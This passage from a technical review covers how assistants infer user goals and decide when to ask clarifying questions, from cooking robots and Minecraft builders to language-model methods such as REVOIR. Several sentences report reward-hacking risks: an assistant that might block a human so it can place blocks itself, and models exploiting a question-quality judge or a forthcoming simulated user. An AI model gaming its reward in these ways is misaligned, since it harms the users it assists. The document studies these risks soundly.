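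Another cooking robot from the same group, described in Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, can ask questions. The human begins with a vague request such as "something healthy", and a language model suggests what the dish might be. The robot asks a question when the entropy of its belief exceeds an interruption cost, which is highest just after a question and then declines. It picks the question it expects to reduce entropy most. Because the decision to ask depends on uncertainty about the dish, the robot may ask even if every likely dish needs the same next ingredient.

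Over 967 simulated runs, the robot made 4.90 mistakes per meal without questions and 4.10 with them. It asked 1.94 questions per meal, so each question prevented about 0.4 mistakes on average. A language model choosing actions by itself made 13.1 mistakes per meal. With a larger language model and questions allowed, the robot made 3.12.

Ghose and colleagues also gave the robot the full list of 30 recipes and many ways to cook each one. It then made only 0.12 mistakes per meal without asking anything. Allowing questions removed those mistakes and raised the share of steps at which it identified the right recipe from 68% to 95%. But it asked 1.23 questions per meal, so each question prevented only about a tenth of a mistake on average. The answers were very informative about the recipe, but the robot already made few mistakes without them. Under a value-of-information rule, it would have asked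 only if an interruption bothered the user less than a tenth as much as a mistake.

Three members of the research group who had not worked on the project also cooked with a real version of this robot. In one trial it asked whether the participant would use the pan or the bowl, and then helped with the salad correctly except for one step. The robot needed 12 to 14 seconds to plan each step. Three trials are too few to show whether people would find its questions worth answering.

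### When people don't fit the user model

Malik and colleagues tested what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the human is teaching. They simulated four kinds of human and trained a robot to expect each kind, in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. The table gives the share of meals that came out right.

| Actual human | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot expects an error-prone teacher | Robot expects a rational non-teacher | Robot expects an error-prone non-teacher |
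|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, teaches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Error-prone, teaches | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Rational, doesn't teach | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Error-prone, doesn't teach | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

In this kitchen, most of the benefit of the human and robot reasoning about each other came from the human's behaviour, which the designer doesn't control, and much less came from the robot's expectations. When the human taught, a robot that expected a rational non-teacher did just as well as a robot that expected to be taught. When the human didn't teach, the robot succeeded at most 74% of the time, whichever user model it used.

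Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study to see whether real people teach a robot as they work with it. The 12 participants were aged 18 to 25, and ten had a technical background. Each cooked with two virtual robots, one whose inference assumed the person was teaching it and one that used standard inference. They did four tasks with each robot, with two to five possible recipes, and had two turns to complete a meal. Across all tasks, the robot that assumed teaching did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.08$). It was clearly better only with five recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it.

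The experimenters told participants which robot was a "student" and which was an "observer", so the pilot doesn't show whether people would teach a robot without being prompted. But many participants said they behaved much the same way with both. One said that with either robot, she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

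## Agents that learned to seek information without being rewarded for it

A planner has to be given a prior over $\theta$ and a user model, but reinforcement learning can do without an explicit version of either. A network that plays many games with a partner who knows the goal, and is rewarded only for how well the task goes, can learn what partners with different goals tend to do. If information raises that reward enough, training should also teach the network to look for it. A question the network learns to ask this way is called emergent, because it arises from the task reward alone. *Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (2016) instead used additional, intrinsic rewards to train agents to gather information.

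*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) is an early demonstration. It trained an assistant network together with a "principal" network that stands in for the human. In most of the games, the two agents move around a five-by-five grid containing ten objects of two kinds. A game lasts ten steps, and at each step both agents move one cell or stay put. An agent collects an object by entering its cell, and both agents receive 1 if the object is the right kind and −1 if it isn't. Only the principal is told which kind is right. The agents can't send messages, so the assistant has to work out the goal from what it sees the principal do. The assistant gets no reward signal until the game is over, so it can't find the goal by trial and error.

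Each agent learns by recurrent Q-learning. Its network estimates $Q(o_t,a_t,h_t)$, the discounted reward it can expect after taking action $a_t$, given its current observation $o_t$ and its memory $h_t$ of the game so far. Training adjusts the network to shrink the square of

$$r_t+\gamma\max_a Q(o_{t+1},a,h_{t+1})-Q(o_t,a_t,h_t),$$

the gap between the estimate and a slightly better-informed one made a step later. The network's weights change over 150,000 training steps and store what is true of every game. The memory starts empty in each game and stores what the assistant has seen in this one. It does the job of the belief $b(\theta)$, although nobody gave the assistant a prior or programmed it to use Bayes' rule.

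### A principal that pays to move

In the first experiment, both agents could see the whole grid. Woodward and colleagues ran it with and without a penalty of 0.4 each time the principal moved, and tested ten trained pairs on 100 new arrangements of objects.

| Who plays | Joint reward, no penalty | Joint reward, principal's moves penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Principal and an assistant without memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
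| Principal and the trained assistant | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Principal and an assistant that sees the goal | 4.9 | 4.0 |

The assistant added 0.6 points when movement was free and 2.4 when movement was penalized. With the penalty, it also took over most of the work, earning 3.2 of the 3.6 points, compared with 1.3 of 4.6 without it. Its initial ignorance of the goal reduced the total by only 0.3 or 0.4 points in both versions. It sometimes inferred the goal from the principal staying still, much as the kitchen robot in Malik and colleagues' paper learned from a human who did nothing.

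Memory was essential. When movement was free, the assistant without memory moved 80% of the time but never collected anything.

In the second experiment, unlike the first, the assistant had to look for information, because each agent could see only the cells next to it and all the objects lay around the edge of the grid. The assistant learned to travel with the principal until one of the principal's moves revealed the goal, and then left to collect objects by itself. The pair earned 4.7, of which 1.9 came from the assistant.

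The assistant chooses a route that keeps the principal in view, which Woodward and colleagues present as active information gathering. But following the principal took little extra walking, because both agents started in the centre and the assistant had to walk to the edge anyway. Each pair also tended to set off in the same direction in every game, and that direction differed between training runs, so an assistant from one run could lose sight of a principal from another on the first step.

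### A question without words

The third experiment tested whether explicit questions and answers could emerge. The grid was a small L-shape with a single object, and again each agent could see only one cell away. In only half of the tasks could the assistant see whether the object was worth collecting. The principal did not know which kind of task it was in, and each of its moves subtracted 0.1 from the shared reward. This penalty discouraged the principal from volunteering information that the assistant might already have.

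When the assistant didn't know whether to collect the object, it moved into the principal's field of view. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it. The assistant collected the object only if it saw that extra step. The average joint reward was 0.4, with −0.1 due to the principal and 0.5 due to the assistant.

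A short calculation shows why this is a good arrangement. Suppose the object is equally likely to be good or bad. An assistant that always knows which it is collects only the good ones and averages 0.5. One that never gets an answer averages 0.5 in the half of tasks where it can see for itself and 0 in the rest, or 0.25 overall. An answer therefore adds 0.5 in the tasks where the assistant doesn't know. If the principal needs one step to see the object, answering takes two steps when the object is good and one when it is bad, which subtracts 0.15 on average. Asking only when necessary gives a joint reward of about 0.43 over all tasks, compared with 0.35 if the principal answered every time without waiting for a question.

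The assistant's reward of 0.5 is therefore strong evidence that it used what the principal told it, since it had no other source. The principal's reward of −0.1, with a spread of 0.1, is less informative because it fits both answering only when asked, which should give about −0.08, and answering every time, which should give −0.15. The evidence that the assistant's approach prompts the answer comes from example games, which Woodward and colleagues show for four of the eight possible tasks.

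In one of those games, the assistant can see that the object is bad and correctly leaves it alone, but later it moves into the principal's view anyway. The principal doesn't respond. Woodward and colleagues conclude that an appearance so late in the game must not count as a well-formed question. The pair had developed a private code in which the meaning of a movement depends on the step at which it happens. Woodward and colleagues suggest that starting the agents at different times might remove this dependence.

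### Ten people and a fruit game

The two networks trained together, so the assistant might have learned to interpret only the principal it trained with. To test this, Woodward and colleagues had ten people take the principal's place in a game about collecting either lemons or plums. The agents received the game as an image, which made training unstable, and 64% of runs failed even with an improved method in which the agents shared part of their value estimate.

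Each participant played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without. They averaged 4.2 with it and 3.8 alone, a statistically significant improvement. The trained principal got 4.6 with the same assistants.

The difference between 4.2 and 4.6 came from misunderstandings. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant inferred the wrong fruit and kept collecting it. Leaving those games out raises the average to 4.7, about the same as with the trained principal. These rounded figures imply an average of roughly 0.5 in the games where the assistant was wrong, far below what people scored by themselves. An assistant able to check its guess before acting could have scored much higher in those games.

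The fruit game offered no such check, and the participants never played the question-and-answer game. The study shows that people can teach an assistant by playing in front of it, at least when told, as these participants were, that it has to learn the correct fruit from them. It doesn't show that a person would realise that an assistant stepping into view was asking a question.

### Building a house nobody has described

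Laidlaw and colleagues scaled the same basic idea from two possible goals to more than $10^{400}$ possible house plans in a Minecraft game. The game uses an 11 by 10 by 10 grid and ten block types, including air, and only the human sees the plan. The shared reward is the reduction in the number of blocks left to place or break, so a correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one usually loses 1.

The assistant was trained to work with a user model that had been fixed beforehand. After ten minutes, real players had built 80% of the house. Two models that maximised reward had finished nearly all of it by then, and they predicted real players' actions poorly. A network that imitated recorded play predicted those actions much better but had built only 41%. Combining imitation with a search for good moves raised this to 75% and kept most of the accuracy. The training data came from just 18 games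 played by five people.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, failed to produce a useful assistant. Early in training, almost every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks, along with other adjustments, helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain from stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

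The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can simulate a game because it is given the rules, but an assistant has to predict what the human will do next and what reward an action will bring. AssistanceZero's network therefore has four outputs. Two, as in AlphaZero, suggest actions and estimate future reward. The third predicts the human's next action. The fourth predicts the goal by giving a probability for each type of block at each location, so the network doesn't have to list the possible houses.

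To choose an action, the search repeatedly simulates what might happen next. At each simulated history $h$, it picks the assistant action with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a_A)+c\,\pi(a_A\mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{b}N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a_A)},$$

where $Q$ is the average return from earlier simulations of that action, $\pi$ is the network's own suggestion, $N$ counts how often the search has tried an action, and $c$ sets how much it favours actions it has rarely tried. It then draws a human action from the network's prediction, adds both actions to the history to get $h'$, and estimates the reward by averaging over the goals that still seem possible:

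$$\hat R(h,a_H,a_A)=\sum_\theta R(s,a_H,a_A;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta\mid h').$$

The network predicts the goal again for each new history, so the search can account for how seeing the human's next move would make a later placement safer. In principle, it can therefore find that waiting is worth it. During training, the network also learns to predict the true plan, which it receives after the fact, but the search is rewarded only for correct blocks, not for better predictions.

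Laidlaw and colleagues compared the result with PPO and with two assistants modelled on how companies build commercial ones. One predicted the human's next action and took it when confident, like an autocomplete tool. The other was further trained on the play of an expert human assistant.

| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by human | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
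| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and search | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and search | Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation and search | Trained on expert's play | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and search | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

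As in the fruit game, the assistant needed a memory. In a separate test, AssistanceZero built 25% of the house with a memory, but its net contribution without one was slightly negative because its mistakes outweighed its correct blocks.

Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built once in each of four conditions, in varying order. They worked alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant trained on expert play, and with a human expert who couldn't see the plan either. Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained on expert play and 4.0 for the human.

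### What the Minecraft assistant learned to do

Laidlaw and colleagues published videos of three behaviours that they call emergent. In one, the assistant watches the human outline a foundation and then digs out the inside. In another, it sees the human start a roof and continues it while the human works elsewhere. In the third, it responds to the human correcting a wall that is too high. Participants in the study also praised how it learned from corrections.

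The assistant learned to watch and to respond to corrections. It did not learn to ask questions, because it can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, and none of these actions sends a message.

Even the assistant's watching may come from avoiding bad guesses rather than seeking information. Placing a block that is more likely to be wrong than right has a negative expected reward, while doing nothing has a reward of zero, so an assistant that never considered what it might learn would also wait until it had seen enough to make a good guess. Switching off the tree search after training did not change performance, so the assistant did not need to look ahead when choosing an action, though the network may have learned during training to act as if it were looking ahead. Separating the two explanations would require a test in which the assistant has to give up an available reward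 to see more, and the study does not include one.

The rules of the game also make questions less necessary. Breaking a misplaced block restores the point lost by placing it, so a quickly corrected mistake barely changes the total reward, and the correction gives the assistant information. Fern and Tadepalli's guarantee for an assistant that offers help relied on mistakes of this kind. The reward function counts the human's effort in making the correction only through the delay.

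### When a behaviour counts as a question

An agent that steps into someone's view may be asking for information or just passing through. Three properties make it more plausible that the agent is asking. First, the behaviour should lower the agent's reward unless it brings useful information, because training is unlikely to remove a habit that does no harm. Second, it should depend on the agent's uncertainty, since an agent that does the same thing when it already knows the answer is following a routine. Third, the agent's next action should depend on the response, because an answer that changes no decision has no value to the agent.

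The last property is easy to misjudge from behaviour alone. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on simple games in which they could message each other before acting. They distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the recipient does. Some of their agents sent messages that revealed their next action but had no effect on the other agent, even though there is no point in signalling to someone who isn't listening. This pattern was a by-product of the task and the structure of the network. Lowe and colleagues recommend testing for listening directly, by changing the message and measuring whether the recipient's choice changes.

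For a question to work, the principal has to react to the assistant's approach, and the assistant has to react to the principal's step. Woodward and colleagues don't report testing either reaction. They could have tested the first by placing an already informed assistant in the principal's view early in the game, and the second by making the principal give the wrong answer. They also didn't vary the penalty in the question-and-answer game. By the calculation above, the exchange should disappear once each of the principal's steps subtracts more than a third of a point, because 1.5 steps would then subtract more than the 0.5 points that the answer adds.

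An earlier study tested more of this with a simpler kind of question. In *Active One-shot Learning*, Woodward and Finn (2017) showed a network 30 handwritten characters from three classes, one at a time. For each character, the network could name the class, for a reward of 1 if right and −1 if wrong, or request the correct label, for a reward of −0.05. The labels changed from one episode to the next, so the network could do better than chance only by using the labels it had requested. It requested about two labels per episode, and when it named a class, it was right 81.8% of the time.

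To test whether the trained network's requests depended on uncertainty, Woodward and Finn showed it either five or ten characters from one class, followed by one from a second class. The network often made requests for the first character and again when the new class appeared, at step six or step eleven. A network following a fixed schedule would have made its requests at the same steps in both cases.

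They also trained networks with larger penalties for mistakes. If a wrong answer subtracts $L$ and the network is right with probability $p$, answering has a higher expected reward than requesting the label when $p-L(1-p)>-0.05$, ignoring any later use of the label. The network should therefore request more labels as $L$ grows, and the results move in that direction.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Share of characters with a request | Accuracy when answering |
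|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 7.2% | 81.8% |
| 5 | 82.5% | 31.8% | 86.4% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 45.6% | 89.3% |
| 20 | 95.0% | 60.6% | 92.8% |

A request also excuses the network from answering, however, so part of the increase may be caution and not a search for information.

Kolb, Lang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Request Guidance in Emergent Communication*, came closest to the intervention that Lowe and colleagues recommend. Their learner carried out instructions such as "go to the purple ball" in a small grid world, and could open a gate to receive a hint from a trained guide. It learned by imitating an expert, with a penalty for each hint. Late in training, it acted without hints about 80% of the time and still almost always succeeded. It opened the gate mainly in difficult situations. The researchers then reversed the learner's decisions to open or close the gate, and found that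 hints improved its choices more in the situations where it had asked for them.

Kolb and colleagues also found that in many runs the fully trained learner was more accurate with the gate always shut than with it always open. They suspect that it had adapted so much to working without hints that unexpected ones lowered its accuracy.

| Behaviour | Effect of asking on the score | Evidence that it depends on uncertainty | Evidence that the response matters |
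|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting a character's label | Subtracts 0.05 | Requests follow the arrival of a new class | Accuracy above chance requires the labels |
| Entering the principal's view | Subtracts about 0.15 through the principal's steps | Example games, one of them ambiguous | The assistant's score, with no intervention |
| Opening the gate for a hint | Adds a penalty during training | More requests in difficult situations | Forcing the gate open or shut |
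| Watching and accepting corrections in Minecraft | No way to ask | Not tested separately | Example games and participants' comments |

In the experiments on labels and hints, the designers gave the agents a way to ask, and the agents learned only when to use it. Woodward and colleagues' assistant had to learn to use an ordinary movement to ask a question. This result is more striking, but the tests supporting it are weaker.

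### Whether later work repeated the result

No one appears to have published a replication of the question-and-answer experiment. Later studies have mostly focused on assistants that watch, or have rewarded questions directly. In *MindZero* (2026), a helper in a grid world watches a person who wants to put together two blocks of particular colours. The helper has to infer the goal from the person's actions early enough to be useful, but helping towards the wrong goal can bring large penalties.

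*PACT* (2026), a system for robots that help people over many days, trains one version of its policy with a reward for good decisions about asking, so that version's questions are not emergent. Staying silent earns 1 if no question was needed and −1 if one was. Asking earns $1-c$ if the question was needed and $-c$ if it wasn't. If a question is needed with probability $n$, asking has the higher expected reward when $n>(1+c)/3$. Under a plain task reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, with $c$ subtracted for a question that always leads to success, the threshold would be $c/2$. At $c=0.1$, the threshold is 37% under PACT's reward and 5% under the task reward. PACT's reward therefore makes the robot ask less often than the task alone would justify, because an unnecessary question forfeits the whole reward for success.

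One reason to reward or build in questions is that an agent trained only on the task must first discover them by chance. In the L-shaped grid, approaching was useless for the assistant until the principal had learned to respond, and responding was useless until the assistant had learned to read the response. Kolb and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with the gate open, so their learner only had to discover when to stop asking. Woodward and Finn made a request one of the three options their network tried whenever it explored. Language models face the same difficulty. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) reports that a model was slow to discover question-asking through reinforcement learning unless its earlier training included conversations with added questions.

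## Language-model assistants that weigh questions against actions

A language model can already phrase a question. To decide whether the question is worth asking, it also needs what a planner is given at the start: a list of things the user might want, a probability for each, and a score for every action. A typed request includes none of these. AssistanceZero could predict a house block by block, but the possible meanings of a sentence have no such grid. Some recent systems have the language model estimate the missing probabilities and scores. Others train it on conversations with a simulated user, so that it never has to calculate them.

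### How REVOIR reaches a decision

REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, estimates the numbers without any training. If a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which exists in several versions, REVOIR first prompts a language model to list what the user might mean. In the question-answering experiments, the list has five hypotheses, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_5$. The model then rates how well each one fits the conversation on a scale from 0 to 10, and REVOIR scales the ratings to add up to one. These weights $w_n$ serve as the belief $b$.

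Next, the model drafts an answer $a$ and scores it under each hypothesis. The value of acting is the average score $G$, minus the cost $C$ to the user of reading the answer:

$$V_{\text{act}}(b)=\sum_n w_n\,G(a,\theta_n)-C(a).$$

To value asking, the model proposes five questions. For each question $q$ it plays the part of the user five times, once per hypothesis, and produces a reply $r_n$. After each reply it revises the weights to $b_n$ and drafts a new answer. The value of asking is

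$$V_{\text{ask}}(b)=\max_q\sum_n w_n\big[V_{\text{act}}(b_n)-C(q)-C(r_n)\big].$$

REVOIR asks the best question if $V_{\text{ask}}$ is greater than $V_{\text{act}}$, and otherwise gives its answer. After a real reply, it repeats the same steps.

If the weights are 0.7 for the 1947 film and 0.3 for the 1994 remake, naming the 1947 actor has an expected score of 0.7. Asking which film the user means has an expected score of 1 minus the penalty for asking, so REVOIR should ask if the penalty is below 0.3. If an answer naming both actors would score 0.9 whichever film the user means, REVOIR should ask only if the penalty is below 0.1.

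This is the one-question rule with estimates in place of known quantities, and the estimates may be inconsistent with each other. The model rates the hypotheses afresh after every reply, so its new weights, averaged over the possible replies, may not equal its old ones. The proof that free information never has negative value requires them to be equal.

### Ambiguous questions

The first benchmark, CondAmbigQA, contains 2,000 queries, each with several possible meanings. One language model plays a user who has one meaning in mind, and another grades the final answer from 0 to 1. In REVOIR's cost function, the user has a word limit per message. The cost is 0 for messages within the limit and rises to 1 at twice the limit.

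Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with REIGN, a variant that differs only in rewarding a concentrated belief, and therefore information gain, instead of a good answer. They also tested ReAct, a common way of prompting a model to alternate written reasoning with actions, and a rule of asking questions until entropy falls below a threshold. The table gives results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, first when the answer ends the conversation and then when the user can correct it. The tight limit is 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, and the loose limit is four times that.

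| Method | Questions, no corrections | Answer score | Questions, corrections possible | Corrections | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, tight limit | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, loose limit | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 0.562 |
| REIGN, tight limit | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| REIGN, loose limit | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 | 1.67 | 0.556 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
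| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |

Without corrections, REIGN asked nine questions under the loose limit and answered no better than REVOIR did after two. It kept narrowing down what the user meant even after doing so had stopped improving the answer. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, the information-gain and entropy rules came close to REVOIR's scores but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

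The gains from asking were small for every method. Under the tight limit, each of REVOIR's questions raised the score by about 0.02, so a user who would accept a larger drop in score to avoid a question would have been better off with an immediate answer. REVOIR could not account for this preference because its cost function gives short questions no penalty, however many it asks. The highest score without corrections, 0.564, came from running ReAct 20 times at each step and taking a majority vote on whether to ask. This used over three times as much text as REVOIR used at any setting.

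ReAct does not explicitly calculate what a question is worth, and more reasoning did not make up for this. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, it asked very few questions above the low level, while its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. The extra reasoning did not justify asking less, because a model can't work out which film someone has in mind just by thinking. The extra effort seems to have gone into composing the answer.

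With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's immediate answers beat every method that asked questions, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had not expected. In reply to the Santa question, it named actors from five productions. A list that covers every meaning is a safe option, like the cheese plate in the kitchen, and it makes asking a question less valuable. The grader did not penalize length, so the benchmark counted the questions a user had to answer but not the extra text they had to read.

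### Corrections as substitutes for questions

If the user can correct a wrong answer, acting also gathers information. Guessing first is then like waiting before asking, since the user has to step in only if the guess is wrong. Suppose the guess is right with probability $p$, a mistake does harm $h$, and a question or a correction costs the user $c$ and tells the assistant everything it needs. As in the earlier calculation for waiting, guessing first is better when

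$$(1-p)(c+h)<c.$$

When a mistake does no harm, guessing is better than asking at any $p$ above zero. At $p=0.9$, guessing is better if the harm is less than nine times the cost of a question.

A wrong answer about a film does almost no harm, so an assistant on this benchmark should ask less when the user can correct it. REVOIR adds the expected gain from a correction to the value of acting, and sets the probability of a correction at one minus the weight of its leading hypothesis. When corrections were possible, its questions fell from 5.57 to 2.58 under the loose limit, and questions and corrections together came to only 3.85. Under the tight limit its questions fell by half, but corrections raised the total slightly, from 1.94 to 2.24. The other methods in the table mostly asked more questions when corrections were possible. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already asked little, almost stopped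 asking under every method except REIGN.

A correction can replace a question only if the user notices the mistake. In a small check of the simulated user, nine people from a university read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 conversations, but they would have accepted ten of the 18 answers it rejected. Some of those ten conflicted with the meaning the user was supposed to have in mind. An assistant that asks less because it expects to be corrected would leave such mistakes in place.

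### Household preferences

In the second benchmark, ADAPT, an assistant cooks in a text-based kitchen for a simulated person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the share of preferences that the result satisfies. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it began cooking, while the competing methods could ask questions while cooking.

When given descriptions of people's preferences as examples, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for people included in the examples and 56.0% for new people. A model fine-tuned to ask questions on this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asks, but asked one eleventh as many questions.

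The decision rule may account for only part of this lead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set a penalty of 0.0005 per question, so a question was worth asking if it raised the score by more than 0.05 percentage points. With a penalty that small, an ideal planner would ask nearly every relevant question, and more answers would never make it do worse. The assistant that always asked scored six points below REVOIR with examples, so it must have asked worse questions or made worse use of the replies. REVOIR also did substantially better when it kept a separate belief about each part of the user's preferences, a feature that concerns how it interprets answers, not when it asks.

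REVOIR's main theoretical weakness is that it looks only one question ahead. It would not message the first of the two dinner guests, because one reply is useless without the other. It also cannot yet mix questions with the steps of a longer task.

REVOIR was tested only with simulated users, although its internal user model differed from the program that played the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues widened the difference by making the user reply "I don't remember exactly" or something similarly unhelpful a fifth of the time, which REVOIR's user model did not account for. REVOIR still gave the best answers when the user couldn't correct it. A user who confidently gives wrong answers would be a harder test, because an unhelpful reply mainly wastes a question.

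### Stakes and confidence thresholds

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same rule, with a fixed penalty for each question. They compared it with asking a set number of questions and with asking until the model's confidence in its best guess passes a threshold. They tried several thresholds and numbers of questions and used each rule's best result, an advantage that a designer choosing a threshold beforehand wouldn't have.

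In the first two of the four domains, the assistant asked yes/no questions to identify one of 100 animals or diagnose one of 15 diseases. A correct answer earned 1 point for an animal and 10 for a disease. In one animal game, the value-of-information rule stopped after eight questions, when the model was 55% confident, because the expected benefit of another answer did not exceed the penalty for asking. A rule with a 90% threshold would have asked nine more questions and made the same correct guess. In one diagnosis, the model reached 90% confidence in the wrong disease after nine questions. Because a mistake would have lost ten points, the value-of-information rule kept asking until question 13, and the diagnosis changed. A single confidence threshold could not have stopped the animal game at 55% and also continued the diagnosis past 90%.

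The next table shows total scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash over ten animal games and one diagnosis.

| Price per question | Best tuned rule | Its score | Value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 90% confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 50% confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

Which tuned rule does best depends on the penalty for each question. The value-of-information rule adapts without tuning and does best at the three lower penalties, but at 0.20 it does worse than never asking. With accurate probabilities this couldn't happen on average, because the rule asks only when it expects the answer's benefit to exceed the penalty. The model must have overestimated that benefit. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for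 diseases. Choosing the question with the highest estimated benefit probably made the overestimate worse, since the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the value-of-information rule scored 14.14, well above the best confidence threshold's 11.49. Always asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.40, so there is little to gain from choosing when to stop if the penalty is that small.

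In the third domain, the assistant chose a flight for someone whose earlier choices it had seen. The rule did best with both models and at both penalties per question tested, though by only 0.02 to 0.04. In the fourth, online shopping from a vague request, the rule made little difference. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, GPT-4.1 scored 0.52 with the rule and 0.54 without asking anything. Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune, but the designer still has to decide how many questions a correct diagnosis is worth.

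### Rewarding the answer or the question

Training can remove the need for these estimates. If a model practises with a simulated user and receives the user's reward, it should learn to ask whenever asking raises that reward. In practice, this depends on the model trying enough questions during training to learn when asking helps.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about financial tables. Some requests lacked a detail, such as which year the user meant, and GPT-4o played a user who knew the full request. They first tested a reward for the correct answer alone, then added two others. The first measured how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer. The second added 0.3 for asking about a request labelled ambiguous and subtracted 0.3 for asking about a clear one or failing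 to ask about an ambiguous one.

| Reward in training | Asks about ambiguous requests | Asks about clear requests | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Correct answer and information | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Correct answer and bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The first reward did not penalize well-formed questions, and the user answered truthfully, so the best response to this user was to ask whenever a request had more than one reading. The model did so less than a tenth of the time and got more answers wrong as a result. Training failed to find the best response because the model never asked questions at the start of reinforcement learning and so had few to learn from. The bonus made it ask, and its answers then improved. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due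 to chance.

On its own, the bonus also favours asking whenever the probability that a request is ambiguous exceeds one third, regardless of how much the answer matters. The fully trained model asked for clarification on about a quarter of the clear requests.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) goes further and leaves task success out of the reward. It rewards a model for producing a passage of reasoning followed by a question in the right format, and for the quality of the question as judged by another language model. The trained model completed 46.2% of booking tasks with a simulated user, up from 25.6%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8.

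Task success rose although the reward didn't measure it, probably because the training conversations were built around requests that couldn't succeed without a question. Good questions and successful bookings coincided in those conversations, but they might not elsewhere. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reward discourages unnecessary questions, and that a model could exploit this by asking long or repetitive ones. During training, the best response is the one the judge scores highest, whether or not the user's answer would change the booking.

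### What the simulated user teaches

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward information instead. They trained a small model to watch another agent handle retail customer service, and to interrupt with a question when the customer's request was unclear. Its reward for a question $q$ and reply $r$ was

$$\frac1L\big[\log P(\theta\mid x,q,r)-\log P(\theta\mid x)\big],$$

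where $x$ is the conversation so far, $\theta$ is the customer's true goal written out in words, and $L$ is the length of that text. Silence earned zero. The reward has no explicit price for a question, but irrelevant exchanges tended to make the model's prediction of the goal worse, so asking them lost reward. In tests on new retail tasks and on airline tasks, which were not part of its training, the trained model asked 1.3 questions per task instead of 4.2.

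The questions raised one agent's average success rate from 15.4% to 17.8%. Giving that agent the customer's full instructions raised it only to 18%, so its remaining failures had nothing to do with unclear requests. Across five agents, most of them stronger than this one, the trained model's questions raised success rates by an average of 3.7 percentage points.

The result depended on how forthcoming the simulated customer was. Deng and colleagues warn that if the customer reveals the goal even in reply to a generic question, the model tends to exploit this for reward without learning to ask properly. But generic questions are the best response to such a customer. "Could you tell me more?" gets as much information as a precise question would, and asking it again gets the rest, so the model gains nothing by working out what is missing.

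They therefore trained the agent with a strict customer, who gives details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. This rewards precise questions, but it may be unrealistic in the opposite direction. Many real customers would answer an open question with exactly the detail the agent needs, and an agent trained with the strict customer would have no reason to ask one.

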